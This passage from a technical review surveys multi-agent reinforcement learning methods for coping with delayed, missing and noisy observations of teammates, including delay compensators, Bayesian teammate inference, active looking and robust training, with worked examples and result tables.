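| Echo with history, critic without delay, teacher | 84.5 | 76.6 | 89.3 | 45.2 |

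The teams in the fourth row had no compensator and acted on the same late observations as those in the first row, yet they won 79% of the smaller battles instead of 0.7%. Late observations therefore contained enough information to win these battles. Most of the drop in win rate at these delays came from a failure to learn. The two training changes worked far better together than separately.

Reconstruction matters more when delays are longer than those in training. In the larger battles with delays of three to nine steps, adding Echo raised the win rate from 7.2% to 27.5%, and the version with history and a teacher reached 45.2%. That version used the teacher's guidance instead of gradually withdrawing true observations. Fu and colleagues report that a teacher improved results without making the reconstructions much more accurate, so part of its benefit must come from better decisions based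 on similar estimates.

Teams without a compensator could also do worse when their observations arrived on time than when they arrived late. With both training changes, they won 80.2% of the smaller battles at a fixed delay of two steps but only 58.1% with no delay. They had probably learned to allow for movement during the delay, and still did so when there was none. The best Echo version won about 86% in both conditions.

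Even that version struggled with long fixed delays. At a fixed delay of six steps, which was within its training range, it won 65.2% of the smaller battles and 19.5% of the larger ones. Random delays are easier because they seldom make all the observations six steps old at once. At eight steps, which it had not been trained on, it won 51.8% and 6.2%, compared with 40.1% and 3.4% for Flash. Fu and colleagues believe that winning is still possible at these delays. They point out that their compensator works only from one agent's viewpoint and ignores how the other agents affect the surroundings.

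Delay did less harm in simpler tasks. In a chase game, a team that trained and played without delay scored 213. With delays of three to nine steps, the range used in training, the best Echo team scored 189 and an uncorrected team scored 127. With delays of six to twelve steps, they scored 178 and 114. In two other tasks, the corrected teams slightly outscored teams that had no delay. Fu and colleagues attribute this to extra training, since the undelayed teams were still improving when their training stopped.

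Echo's performance usually falls less than Flash's as delays grow, but Echo is slower. For a delay of six steps in the chase game, Echo took about 0.02 seconds per reconstruction, compared with 0.004 for Flash. A robot that makes fifty decisions a second has only 0.02 seconds for each, so running Echo would take all of that time and add another step of delay. Training for the StarCraft battles, including training the teacher, took an average of 58.3 hours with Echo and 34.5 with Flash.

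### Adding a filter to a finished policy

All of these changes require a team that can still be trained. Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Decoupled Delay Compensation*, leave the policy unchanged and put an estimator between it and the delayed observations. They record the team playing without delay, late in its original training, when its behaviour has become stable. A recurrent network learns from these recordings to predict how each teammate's position, velocity and other relevant features will change in the next step.

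During operation, the estimator combines the network's predictions with new readings, as in a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking an object from noisy measurements. Suppose a reading arrives that is three steps old.

1. The estimator returns to its last confirmed estimate and predicts forward to the time of the reading. Say it expects the teammate at 10 metres, with an error variance P of 1.
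2. It compares this prediction with the reading, say 12 metres with an error variance R of 3. The new estimate moves towards the reading by the fraction P/(P + R), here a quarter, which gives 10.5 metres.
3. It saves this estimate and predicts three more steps to reach the present. If the teammate moves one metre per step, the policy receives 13.5 metres.
4. When the next reading arrives, it starts again from the saved 10.5 metres and discards the 13.5, so that errors in the longer prediction don't accumulate.

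If several readings arrive together, the estimator processes them in order. If none arrives, it keeps predicting.

The procedure needs time stamps, a fixed decision rate, and readings from each teammate that arrive in the order they were sent. It also assumes an agent observes itself perfectly. Mednikov and Gal describe the readings as messages, but their experiments delay what the environment shows each agent, so the same estimator could work with late sightings if the sensor recorded their times.

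They tested it in six simulated environments and reported most results as graphs. The third column below describes a simpler filter that assumes smooth motion instead of learning how teammates move. The last column shows what the update in step 2 added to prediction alone when observations were noisy.

| Environment | Learned filter under delay | Simpler filter | Benefit of the update under noise |
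|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: agents cover landmarks | Comparable to Rainbow Delay Compensation | – | – |
| Tag: agents chase a target | Comparable to Rainbow Delay Compensation | – | – |
| Buzz Wire: agents guide a shared object | More precise than no correction | About as good | None |
| Balance: agents keep a shared object level | Better than both alternatives | Slight improvement | Small |
| Reacher: agents control parts of one robot arm | Less overshoot | Failed | Small |
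| Walker2d: agents control parts of a walking robot | Kept walking over a much wider range of delays | Failed | Large |

The walking robot benefited most from the correction. Without it, the robot collapsed even at the shortest delays, because a late reading from one leg quickly makes the other leg's movement wrong. For a six-step delay, the filter took about 0.007 seconds on hardware similar to that used by Fu and colleagues, which is close to Flash's time and well below Echo's.

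Mednikov and Gal compared their filter with Rainbow Delay Compensation only on the two simple tasks. They didn't test the StarCraft battles, where delay did the most damage and the earlier method struggled with long delays. Their filter is also less independent of training than its name suggests. In the two robot simulations, they had to smooth the agents' actions so that the network would learn the motion instead of the jitter, so a finished policy with jerky movements might not be predictable enough. The network also learns from recordings of teammates acting without delay, and teammates may move differently once every agent acts on estimates.

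### What prediction cannot recover

A predictor can work out only the part of a teammate's behaviour that follows from what the agent has already seen. It can extrapolate a steady run down a corridor, but not a turn the teammate makes because of something only she knows.

The card game from the calculation of misreading losses shows this limit exactly. If the observer sees the signaller's action before having to reply, the pair can still score 10 despite the delay. Otherwise, the observer has to reply without it. The signaller's card is random and private, so even a predictor trained on a million games can only give each card a probability of one half. The convention then averages 5 points, and the pair does best by playing safe and scoring 8. Chen, Meng and colleagues found a similar threshold for a single agent. In one of their examples, a short delay doesn't change the best achievable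 result, but a slightly longer one lowers it substantially.

An action gives an observer information only to the extent that the observer could not predict it. This follows from Bayes' rule, because seeing an action the observer had predicted with certainty would not change the observer's belief. Compensators therefore help most where teammates coordinate through regular movement, and least where they rely on actions as signals.

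Both methods also train their models to minimise squared error for quantities such as position, which can make an unpredictable choice look predictable. If a teammate at a junction turns left or right with equal probability, the model predicts the average of the two positions, which is straight ahead, where the teammate will never be. The policy then receives one position as if it were certain, when it needs information about both possibilities.

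Mednikov and Gal suggest training the policy together with the filter in future, so that the policy can act more cautiously when the filter's estimated error is large. That would require a better error estimate. To save computing time, their present filter increases uncertainty in the same way whatever the teammate is doing, so its estimated error would be no larger at a junction than in a corridor.

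Their experiments give some evidence of the limit. In Spread and Tag, the network's normalised prediction error levelled off at about 0.20, whereas the lowest errors were for the two robots with smooth movements. Mednikov and Gal attribute the difference partly to teammates' intentions, which an agent can't observe directly. But Spread and Tag also use coarse time steps and discrete actions, which make each change larger and harder to predict. The experiments don't separate these causes, so the 0.20 error doesn't measure how much private information the agents had.

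### Choosing a remedy

If the agents mainly need to converge on a position or speed, a designer should first make sure that each agent uses its own current state, and then reduce how strongly it responds to the difference between its state and the others'. Neither step requires learning. When the measured difference itself arrives late, the consensus bound gives a starting point for setting the strength of the response.

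If a team can still be trained and its delay is constant and known, including past actions in the input adds little overhead. Past actions are most useful when the delay is long compared with the time the situation takes to change. Agents that push or pull on one another should be given a longer history as well.

When delays vary between teammates, the StarCraft results support starting with the two training changes, which are giving the critic undelayed observations and giving the agents true observations that are gradually withdrawn. These changes add no computation during operation and produced most of the gain within the range of delays used in training. If longer delays are likely, a compensator is worth adding. Flash suits fast decisions and fairly steady delays, while Echo suits delays that vary widely, provided 0.02 seconds is an acceptable computation time.

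The separate filter works well when the policy is already finished, the teammates move smoothly, and the designer has undelayed recordings of the team and reliable time stamps. It is the obvious choice for a walking robot but works poorly for Hanabi.

If an action carries private information, the designer has to get that information to the observer sooner or let the observer wait for it. When neither is possible, the team should use a strategy that doesn't depend on the signal, as the card players do when they settle for 8 points.

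## Working out what unseen teammates are doing

When a teammate is working behind a wall, an agent may never see what she did, even after a delay. The agent then has to infer her behaviour from its own past observations and actions. This works only if her behaviour changes something the agent can see.

### Two types of teammate behind a wall

Suppose a robot shares a warehouse with a teammate it can't see. The teammate is either a stocker, which carries crates to a shelf the robot can see, or a sorter, which mostly arranges crates elsewhere. Each minute, a new crate appears on the shelf with probability 0.6 if the teammate is a stocker and 0.2 if it is a sorter. The robot starts with equal probabilities for the two roles and updates them with Bayes' rule after each look at the shelf.

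| Minute | What the robot sees | Probability of a stocker | Probability of a sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | A new crate | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | No new crate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | A new crate | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The unchanged shelf in minute 2 is evidence too, because a sorter leaves the shelf unchanged twice as often as a stocker.

If a conveyor belt also drops a crate on the same shelf with probability 0.3 each minute, the chance of seeing something new becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72 with a stocker and 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44 with a sorter. The same three observations then raise the probability of a stocker to only 0.57. Like the drone that can't tell a teammate's pull from a gust of wind, the robot can't tell whether its teammate or the belt caused a change.

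### Leaving the inference to memory

A real robot isn't given these probabilities, so it has to learn them in some form. The simplest way is to train a recurrent network on the team's reward and hope that it learns to infer the teammate's type. The network's memory is a list of numbers that it updates with every observation. This memory need not store anything about the teammate, and *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) investigates when it does.

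In one study, a learner played Overcooked, a computer game in which two players make soup in a shared kitchen. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve. The learner wasn't told these speeds, but it had an extra action for choosing which of the two jobs its partner did. After training the learner, the researchers paired it with 46 partners and tested whether a linear classifier could predict each partner's speeds from the learner's memory. The classifier did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but its accuracy improved as the learner and its partner worked together.

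Learners that met equally varied partners but couldn't assign the jobs stored much less about them, less even than learners that had trained with a single partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues therefore identify influence over a partner's actions as the condition for learning about that partner, because it makes the partner's abilities worth knowing. In Tessera and colleagues' prediction game, agents similarly learned to read others only when the task required it.

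Unlike these learners, who could see the kitchen, the "blind" agents in another experiment received only their own location, direction and held object, and the contents of their own cell. Their partners ranged from reliable to almost random. The blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that blind agents model their partners too. The soup counts support only the weaker claim that memory and varied training help, because an agent could also do well with a routine that works even with bad partners.

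### Keeping a belief over known teams

The alternative is to give the agent an explicit list of possibilities, as in the warehouse. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins an existing team without agreeing on anything beforehand. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes Bayesian updating over teammate types as the dominant method, often starting with an equal probability for each type.

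Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, replace the hand-written probabilities with a learned classifier. Their method has three steps:

1. The agent practises with every known team on every known task. It records its own actions and observations, and learns a separate policy for each combination of team and task.
2. A recurrent classifier trains on these recordings, each labelled with its combination, until it can estimate the probability of every combination from a partial recording.
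3. In use, the classifier updates its probabilities pₖ at every step, and the agent draws its action from the mixture π(a) = Σₖ pₖ πₖ(a), where πₖ is the policy for combination k.

Training therefore requires labels and rewards, but not the true state or a record of the teammates' actions. Once trained, the agent has only its own observations and actions. Earlier methods needed more information. The table follows Ribeiro and colleagues' account, except for LIAM, which Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) introduced in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

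| Method | What it needs beyond the agent's own observations and actions | When |
|---|---|---|
| PLASTIC | The full state and teammates' actions | In use |
| PO-GPL and FEAT | Teammates' actions | In use |
| ODITS | The full state and teammates' actions | In training |
| LIAM | Teammates' observations and actions | In training |
| ATPO | An expert's model of each team and task | Before use |
| RecBayes | A label for each recording | In training |

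ATPO comes closest to the warehouse calculation, because it applies Bayes' rule to explicit tables of probabilities. In *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022), ATPO gradually identified which of three types of teammate it had in a pursuit game on a 5 × 5 grid. But using tables limits how large a problem it can handle. The largest that Ribeiro and colleagues cite had 4,831 states, and computing the policies took up to 12 hours.

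The tests of RecBayes used grids with up to 970,200 states. In one game the team collects food that some agents can't lift alone, and in the other it surrounds its prey. The RecBayes agent sees the 5 × 5 cells around itself, including any teammates there, so it can often watch them move even though it isn't told their actions. Each team used one of three strategies, such as heading straight for the nearest target. The tasks differed in which side of the target each member had to approach from.

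In each trial, the new agent replaced a random member of the team. The baselines were the original member, agents that knew the team and task from the start, and an agent that acted at random. The table gives the average number of steps to finish on the larger grid for the version of RecBayes whose policies learn with a model of the environment. The score in the last column is 1 for the original member and 0 for the random agent.

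| Game and what is unknown | Original member | Told team and task | RecBayes | Random | RecBayes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, task | 9.3 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 411.8 | 0.94 |
| Food, team | 11.5 | 15.2 | 25.9 | 230.2 | 0.93 |
| Food, both | 10.3 | 18.8 | 35.5 | 339.0 | 0.92 |
| Prey, task | 12.1 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 457.7 | 0.89 |
| Prey, team | 42.2 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 271.1 | 1.10 |
| Prey, both | 25.0 | 17.9 | 34.4 | 353.0 | 0.97 |

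Ribeiro and colleagues count a score above 0.90 as near-optimal, and this version reached it in 11 of 12 settings across both grid sizes. That standard is generous because random play is so slow that a team can take more than three times as long as the original team and still score 0.94. The better comparison is with the agent that knew the team and task. Compared with that agent, RecBayes lost little or nothing when only the team was unknown in the prey game, but took more than three times as long when the task was unknown.

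Being unsure of the task slowed trials more than being unsure of the team, even though the classifier recognised tasks more easily. A likely reason is that an agent on the wrong side of the target occupies a place that a teammate needs.

RecBayes covers only known teams. Its probabilities always add up to 1 across those teams, so the classifier can't indicate that a team is unfamiliar. The experiments also don't include a recurrent policy trained with all the teams, so they can't show that an explicit belief about the team works better than ordinary memory.

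### What an explicit model adds to memory

LIAM, a method from Papoudakis and colleagues, compresses the agent's own history into a short summary. During training, a second network tries to reconstruct the teammate's observations and actions from this summary, which forces the summary to contain information about the teammate. The second network is discarded after training. In three games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that saw its teammates' observations and actions than to those of a recurrent policy trained without the reconstruction task. A classifier of teammate types did almost as well as LIAM in the game where the types were clearly distinct, and worse in the other two. Only one of the three games was purely cooperative, and agents in that game could also send messages.

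A more recent method predicts where a hidden partner is as well as how it behaves. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents for a cooking game in which each sees only the 7 × 7 cells around it. One part of the network predicts the partner's next actions and longer-term habits, and another predicts its location. Training for the location part accounts for how far the partner could have moved since the agent last saw it. On an open floor, a partner that can move one cell per step could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 61 after five and 221 after ten.

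The agents played with 12 partners they had never met. The researchers also tried to improve the simulated training partners by modelling them with information from both players' views.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Recurrent policy | 163.3 |
| With beliefs about the partner | 183.1 |
| With improved training partners | 181.6 |
| With both | 249.0 |

The first gain from beliefs could be due to chance, since the standard errors were 11 to 12 points, but the beliefs clearly helped with improved training partners. When Yang and colleagues blocked the beliefs in a finished agent, its actions changed little while the partner was in view, more once the partner had disappeared, and less again after a long absence. This is expected because the belief adds little to a clear view and becomes vague as the number of possible locations grows.

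### Filling in missing observations

A third approach predicts the observations themselves. *Centralized training with hybrid execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) introduces MARO, a method for teams whose members share their observations over an unreliable channel. A recurrent network learns how every agent's observation changes from one step to the next. If a teammate's observation doesn't arrive, the agent uses the network's estimate instead and bases the next estimate on that one. The compensators for delay work on the same principle, but here the missing observation may never arrive.

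MARO's agents start from shared observations, so they don't coordinate only by watching one another. Every observation arrives at the first step of an episode, and after that each arrives with a probability drawn at random for that episode. The experiments therefore show how well a team continues after losing contact. They show little about what agents could learn about one another by watching alone, because a shared observation contains everything a teammate sees, whereas a glimpse of the teammate shows where it is.

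In one task, one agent knows a landmark's position but not its own, and the other knows both agents' positions but not the landmark's. With one learning algorithm, agents that used only their own observations scored −114.5, where higher is better. Agents trained with random gaps, which they filled with zeros, scored −34.8, and MARO scored −29.6. Across six tasks and four learning algorithms, MARO was best or tied for best in 22 of the 24 combinations.

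Both exceptions were in a food-collecting task, where MARO did worse than agents that ignored their teammates' observations, scoring 0.35 against 0.38 with one algorithm and 0.44 against 0.55 with another. Santos and colleagues suggest this happened because the policies had never had to rely almost entirely on estimates during training. When they trained the policies with gaps that the network filled in, the scores rose to 0.52 and 0.60, level with the best alternatives. But this training didn't help in every task, so they treat it as a setting to tune.

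### When different behaviour leaves the same evidence

All these methods fail if a teammate's possible activities look the same to the agent. If stockers and sorters filled the shelf equally often, the warehouse robot's belief would stay at 0.5 however long it watched. Papoudakis and colleagues note this limit of LIAM, which would then learn only an average over the possible teammates.

*Global Coherence* (2026) gives the exact limit on how reliably a team can succeed when several situations produce the same observation. If one action is right in all of them, the team can take it without knowing which situation it is in. Otherwise, no policy succeeds every time, and a small optimisation problem gives the best success rate the team can guarantee. If two situations look the same but require different actions, the best guarantee is 50%, achieved by tossing a coin. If there are three look-alike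 situations and three actions, and each action is right in a different pair of situations, choosing at random succeeds two times in three.

Some details about teammates can also be ambiguous while others are clear. In *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief*, Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues (2026) trained agents to infer their teammates' positions by watching an outsider that reacts to the whole team. In one simulation, a team herds an animal-like agent towards a goal, and the agent moves away from each herder with a strength that depends on distance. Its path depends on the sum of these pushes, so the path would be the same if two herders swapped places. The learned estimates captured the centre of the team well but not the differences between its members' positions, which they estimated badly.

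With the new method, the herders succeeded in 92.0% of episodes, compared with 13.3% when each chose whom to watch and predicted everyone else. In a football drill the figures were 36.8% and 0%, though even players who saw everything succeeded in only 67.3%. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the alternative predicted teammates with the expert controller that had guided their training instead of the policies they actually followed. Still, the herding result shows that an agent doesn't always have to resolve an ambiguity, since herders that can swap roles don't need to know which of them is where.

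### Moving to see more

When the ambiguity does matter, an agent can go and look. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 points if its work suits the teammate's type and 4 if it doesn't. With the conveyor running, its belief in a stocker is 0.57, so acting on that belief earns 0.57 × 10 + 0.43 × 4 ≈ 7.4 on average. Walking to a doorway that reveals the type would guarantee 10, minus the cost of the walk, so the walk pays if it costs less than 2.6 points. Without the conveyor the belief is 0.82, and the walk is worth at most 1.1. In general,

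value of a conclusive look = (probability of being wrong without it) × (loss from being wrong).

If both types call for the same work, the loss is zero and the robot should stay where it is.

Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, computed complete plans for two such problems. In the first, someone walks along a corridor towards one of 21 doors, which only the observer can open. At each step, the observer can work, which earns 10 points, look, which loses 2, or open a door, which earns 100 if it is the right door at the right moment and loses 100 otherwise. Looking therefore leaves the observer 12 points worse off than working. In the second problem, the observer must leave its workstation and walk to where it can see the other agent.

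| What the observer does | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the other agent at all times for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Balances work and looking | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only looks and helps | 68.1 | 53.3 |

In the corridor, the observer's best plan was to work first and look later, because an early look reveals little about which door the person will choose. A few well-timed looks gave most of the benefit of watching constantly. But the observer knew exactly how the other agent would move towards each possible goal, and the planning software couldn't handle more than about 6,000 states.

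RecBayes doesn't plan its observations this way. Each of its policies was trained with one known team and task, where looking around to identify the team had no benefit, so mixing the policies doesn't add that skill.

A better view doesn't help if the teammate's current actions fit several goals. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers towards situations where the possible goals require different next actions. If a person may be making a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the ingredients that both need. Once everything is on the table, the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the goal. The robot's planner weighs learning the goal against making progress on the meal, which hardly conflict in this example because someone had to fetch the ingredients anyway.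 Ghose and colleagues report that the robot inferred goals earlier and more accurately than with the methods they compared. The robot had a list of the possible meals, saw everything the person did, and could assume that the person wouldn't change plans.

These calculations leave out the effect that looking can have on teammates. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) warns that exploratory actions can influence the other agent in unintended ways. The risk is greater in a team that coordinates by watching, because teammates may read the exploratory action as a signal. For example, if a robot leaves its shelf to look through the doorway, the stocker may think it has finished its job and stop bringing crates.

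## Training agents to withstand noisy observations

Sometimes agents can't move to get a better view and must act on poor readings. As the card game showed, training with perfect observations prepares them badly for this, so the obvious remedy is to add errors to the observations during training. What agents learn then depends on which errors the designer chooses and whether training rewards good average performance or good worst-case performance.

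### Average case and worst case

Let J(π, u) be the team's expected return when it uses joint policy π under disturbance u. Average-case training looks for the policy that maximises

E[J(π, u)], where u comes from a chosen probability distribution.

Worst-case training looks for the policy that maximises

min J(π, u), where u ranges over a chosen set U.

To train agents for the worst case, the designer only has to specify which disturbances are possible, whereas training for the average case also requires specifying how likely each one is.

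The two can choose different policies in the card game. Suppose misreadings are split evenly between the two wrong actions, so the signalling convention earns 10 − 7.5ε. Suppose also that half of all days are foggy, and that the observer misreads 4% of actions on clear days and 40% on foggy days.

| Strategy | Clear day | Foggy day | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling convention | 9.7 | 7.0 | 8.35 | 7.0 |
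| Playing safe | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Average-case training selects the convention, and would do so as long as fewer than 63% of days were foggy. Worst-case training selects the safe strategy, however rare fog is. A pair that could recognise fog would average 8.85, better than either strategy, by signalling only on clear days. But both players would have to recognise it. If the signaller alone switched to B, the observer would take B for a misread signal and guess between a and c, which yields 4.

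### Adding random noise

The simplest form of average-case training adds random errors to what the agents observe. *Rigidity-Based Multi-UAV Trajectory Optimization for Rapid Cooperative Emergency Target Localization* (2026) describes a version for drones in which the training software draws a new positioning error at the start of every episode. These errors affect the drones' own positions, not their observations of one another.

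When errors change at every step, averaging nine readings of a stationary teammate would cut the typical error to a third. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that lasts for a whole episode, such as the distortion from a dirty lens.

*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) shows that training with noise that averages out to zero may not prepare a policy for errors that don't. A robot hand learned to assemble objects while their estimated positions had random errors with a standard deviation of one centimetre, and it coped fairly well when the standard deviation was raised to three. A constant offset, such as a misaligned camera might cause, was more harmful. In a task with a syringe, large offsets made the policy perform worse than one that received no information about the objects. The experiment involved a single robot and errors in object positions, but a misaligned camera would shift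 a robot's view of its teammates in the same way.

The noise level should vary in training too. In *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024), each member of a pair had a noisy view of the problem they shared. Agents trained at fixed noise levels failed to use a partner's better information, and the pair did only as well as if both had the worse view. Training with varied noise levels removed this loss. The noise affected the agents' knowledge of the problem, not their view of each other's actions.

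### Training against the worst disturbance

Random errors seldom hit a neural network's weak points. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses attacks that target them deliberately. Four agents on an 8 × 8 grid must each reach a goal without blocking one another. Each agent sees the 5 × 5 cells around it as three layers of zeros and ones, which mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. An attack can change every number by up to a fixed limit, such as 0.2, to try to make the agent abandon the action it would otherwise prefer.

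Ahmed replaced about 30% of the training observations with attacked ones and added two penalties. Here D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, o is an observation, and δ is a disturbance within the budget.

- Worst-case penalty: E[max over δ of D(π(·|o), π(·|o + δ))]
- Average-case penalty: E[D(π(·|o), π(·|o + δ))], with δ drawn at random

The worst-case penalty starts at zero and grows early in training, so the agents can begin to learn the task before they have to act consistently. Ahmed also kept the saved version that did best under attack, rather than the one with the best undisturbed score. A second method continues the training with a smoothing term that penalises the policy if random noise easily changes its preferred action.

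| Training (% of agents that reach their goal) | Undisturbed | Average of 21 disturbances | Worst of the 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Against attacks | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
| Against attacks, then with smoothing | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Against attacks, then smoothed by imitation | 57.5 | 61.4 | 0.8 |

The last row comes from a network that learned smoothness from recordings of a finished agent. The network's actions led it into situations the recordings didn't cover.

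The disturbances affected obstacles, other agents and goals together, so the gains don't show that the agents became better at interpreting observations of their teammates. With a budget of 0.2, the attacks also leave every one at 0.8 or above and every zero at 0.2 or below, so rounding would recover the original observation. The training corrected the network's oversensitivity to small changes in its input. Only some of the other disturbances, such as flipping random cells, resemble a sensor that reports a teammate who isn't there.

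These are not true worst cases either. A ten-step search for harmful changes, run from five starting points, left ordinary agents with 72.5% success at a budget of 0.2. Ahmed reports that a simpler one-step attack with the same budget reduced their success to 2.5%, so the longer search must have missed much worse disturbances.

### Preparing for the same worst case

Disturbances are especially harmful when they make agents disagree. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) shows, in tests across 22 environments, that disturbances can keep agents from collaborating by misaligning their views of their surroundings. Agents can also fail to coordinate because each prepares for a different worst case.

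*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for value factorisation, a family of training methods that split the team's expected return into one value function per agent. The split is designed so that if each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the team takes its best joint action. In the simplest version, the agents' values add up to the team's.

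In an example from their paper, two agents each choose between two actions, here called left and right, without knowing which of two environments they are in.

| First agent, second agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Left, right | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Right, left | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right, right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The team's best guarantee is 0.7, which it gets when both agents choose the same action. The first agent's share of the value is 0 or 0.2 for left and 0.3 or 0.1 for right, depending on the environment. Its worst cases are 0 for left and 0.1 for right, so it chooses right. The second agent's worst cases are 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, so it chooses left. Together, these choices guarantee only 0.6. Each agent has compared its two actions using values from different environments, although the agents can only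 be in one.

Qu and colleagues instead take every agent's values from the environment that is worst for the team. This works if a single environment is worst for every joint action, which their theory ensures by letting the environment vary independently for each history and joint action. Their example has no such environment, so it illustrates the problem better than the solution. If both agents use environment 1, they choose right and left, and if both use environment 2, they choose left and right, which guarantees only 0.4.

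The environments that training has to allow for form the uncertainty set, and its radius ρ says how far they can differ from the training environment. In one version, the next situation follows the training environment with probability 1 − ρ and can be anything at all with probability ρ. If the worst situation is worth nothing, the value that training aims for becomes

reward now + γ(1 − ρ) × value of the next situation.

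This is ordinary learning with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the factor drops to 0.891, so the agents give less weight to distant rewards. Training doesn't require noisy observations.

Qu and colleagues tested this version in a StarCraft battle with three units against five. Each agent saw every enemy's position with a random error whose standard deviation was 0.75 on the game's normalised scale. A small ρ raised the win rate significantly over five training runs. As ρ grew, the gain rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall to excessive caution. The formula may explain this, since at ρ = 1 only the immediate reward would count. Lowering the discount factor directly should produce the same gain.

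The noise affected only observations of opponents, so we can learn little from the test about reading teammates. The noise also violated the theory's assumption that the agents' observations together reveal the full state.

### Learning what to trust

A designer can let a policy learn which inputs to attend to, instead of making it less sensitive to all of them. Kilinc and Montana (2018) studied an extreme case in *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations*. Three agents had to reach landmarks, but in half of the scenarios only one agent saw the landmarks' true positions, and none of them knew whose view was right. The noise affected how the agents saw objects, but they saw one another correctly.

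In their remedy, each agent learns how much priority to give to sharing its observation, and the observation with the highest priority is broadcast to all agents. In the hardest of these scenarios, the agent nearest the centre had the true view, so the agents had to work out from one another's positions whose observation to trust. They broadcast the right one 89% of the time. A policy that received all three observations without this selection failed completely.

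Motokawa and Sugawara removed the broadcast in *Distributed Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Coordination against Noise* (2022). Their method, DA3-X, uses attention, which gives each cell in an agent's view a weight. Six agents collected objects, each for its own reward, while noise flipped the markers for agents, objects and walls. When the outer ring of the view was pure noise, the learned weights there were almost zero, and the team collected 230 objects per episode, compared with 232 without the noisy ring. But a standard network without attention also dropped by only two, from 210 to 208, so it must have learned to ignore the ring too. Attention helped more when noise covered the whole view, where the team collected 81 objects with it and 42 without it.

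In another experiment, the view was clear, but two of the six agents wandered about without collecting anything. A learner gave a nearby working teammate a weight of 0.125 and left an object to it. It rightly gave a wanderer a weight of only 0.028 and took the object itself. However, the wanderers always had the same identity numbers, which the other agents could see, so the learners may have memorised whom to ignore instead of judging behaviour.

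Standard attention weights add up to 1, which means that an agent can't distrust all its sources at once. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) changes the formula to

weight of source k = wₖ exp(sₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ exp(sⱼ)),

where sₖ is the source's relevance and wₖ is how far the agent trusts it. Three equally relevant sources would normally get a third each. With s = 0 and w = 0.01, each now gets about 1%. The method weighs received messages, but the same formula could weigh sightings of teammates.

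### Averaging errors within groups

Mingqian Li (2026), in *SIGMA*, starts from the idea that noise affects closely cooperating agents in related ways. The method groups agents by how similar their observations are, not by the measured effect of noise:

1. A clustering algorithm groups agents with similar observations and revises the groups periodically. An agent unlike the rest forms its own group.
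2. A network encodes the observations and averages the results within each group. Averaging four independent errors of equal size halves the typical error.
3. An attention mechanism combines information from all the groups, and each agent receives its group's result alongside its own history.

The agents therefore pool their observations while they play, which requires a data link. The table compares SIGMA's win rates with those of QMIX (a standard value-factorisation method) and HYGMA (an earlier method that also groups agents). The noise level is the standard deviation of the error.

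| Battle | Method | No noise | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | QMIX | 79.9% | 35.6% | 40.0% | 11.9% |
| 5 against 6 | HYGMA | 96.9% | 88.8% | 83.1% | 0.3% |
| 5 against 6 | SIGMA | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 against 9 | QMIX | 83.1% | 82.3% | 65.9% | 16.3% |
| 8 against 9 | HYGMA | 98.5% | 88.1% | 77.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 against 9 | SIGMA | 97.2% | 95.0% | 91.9% | 94.4% |

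Each figure comes from one training run. Some win rates rise as the noise increases, which suggests that differences of a few points are due to chance. The gaps at the highest noise level are far too large to be chance, but they are hard to interpret. StarCraft's features mostly lie between −1 and 1, so errors with a standard deviation of 5 should obscure them. A team that still wins 94% of its battles may be following a routine that hardly depends on what it sees, and a run with blank observations would test this. The noise also affected everything the agent observed, including its teammates, its opponents and itself.

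Li measured how much noise changed each agent's estimates of its actions' values. These changes had a correlation of 0.31 within groups and 0.08 between groups in the smaller battle, and 0.35 and 0.27 in the larger one. The higher correlation within groups may be a result of the grouping rather than a reason for it. Members of a group share an averaged representation, so an error in one member's observation reaches the others by design.

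### Whether robustness costs performance without noise

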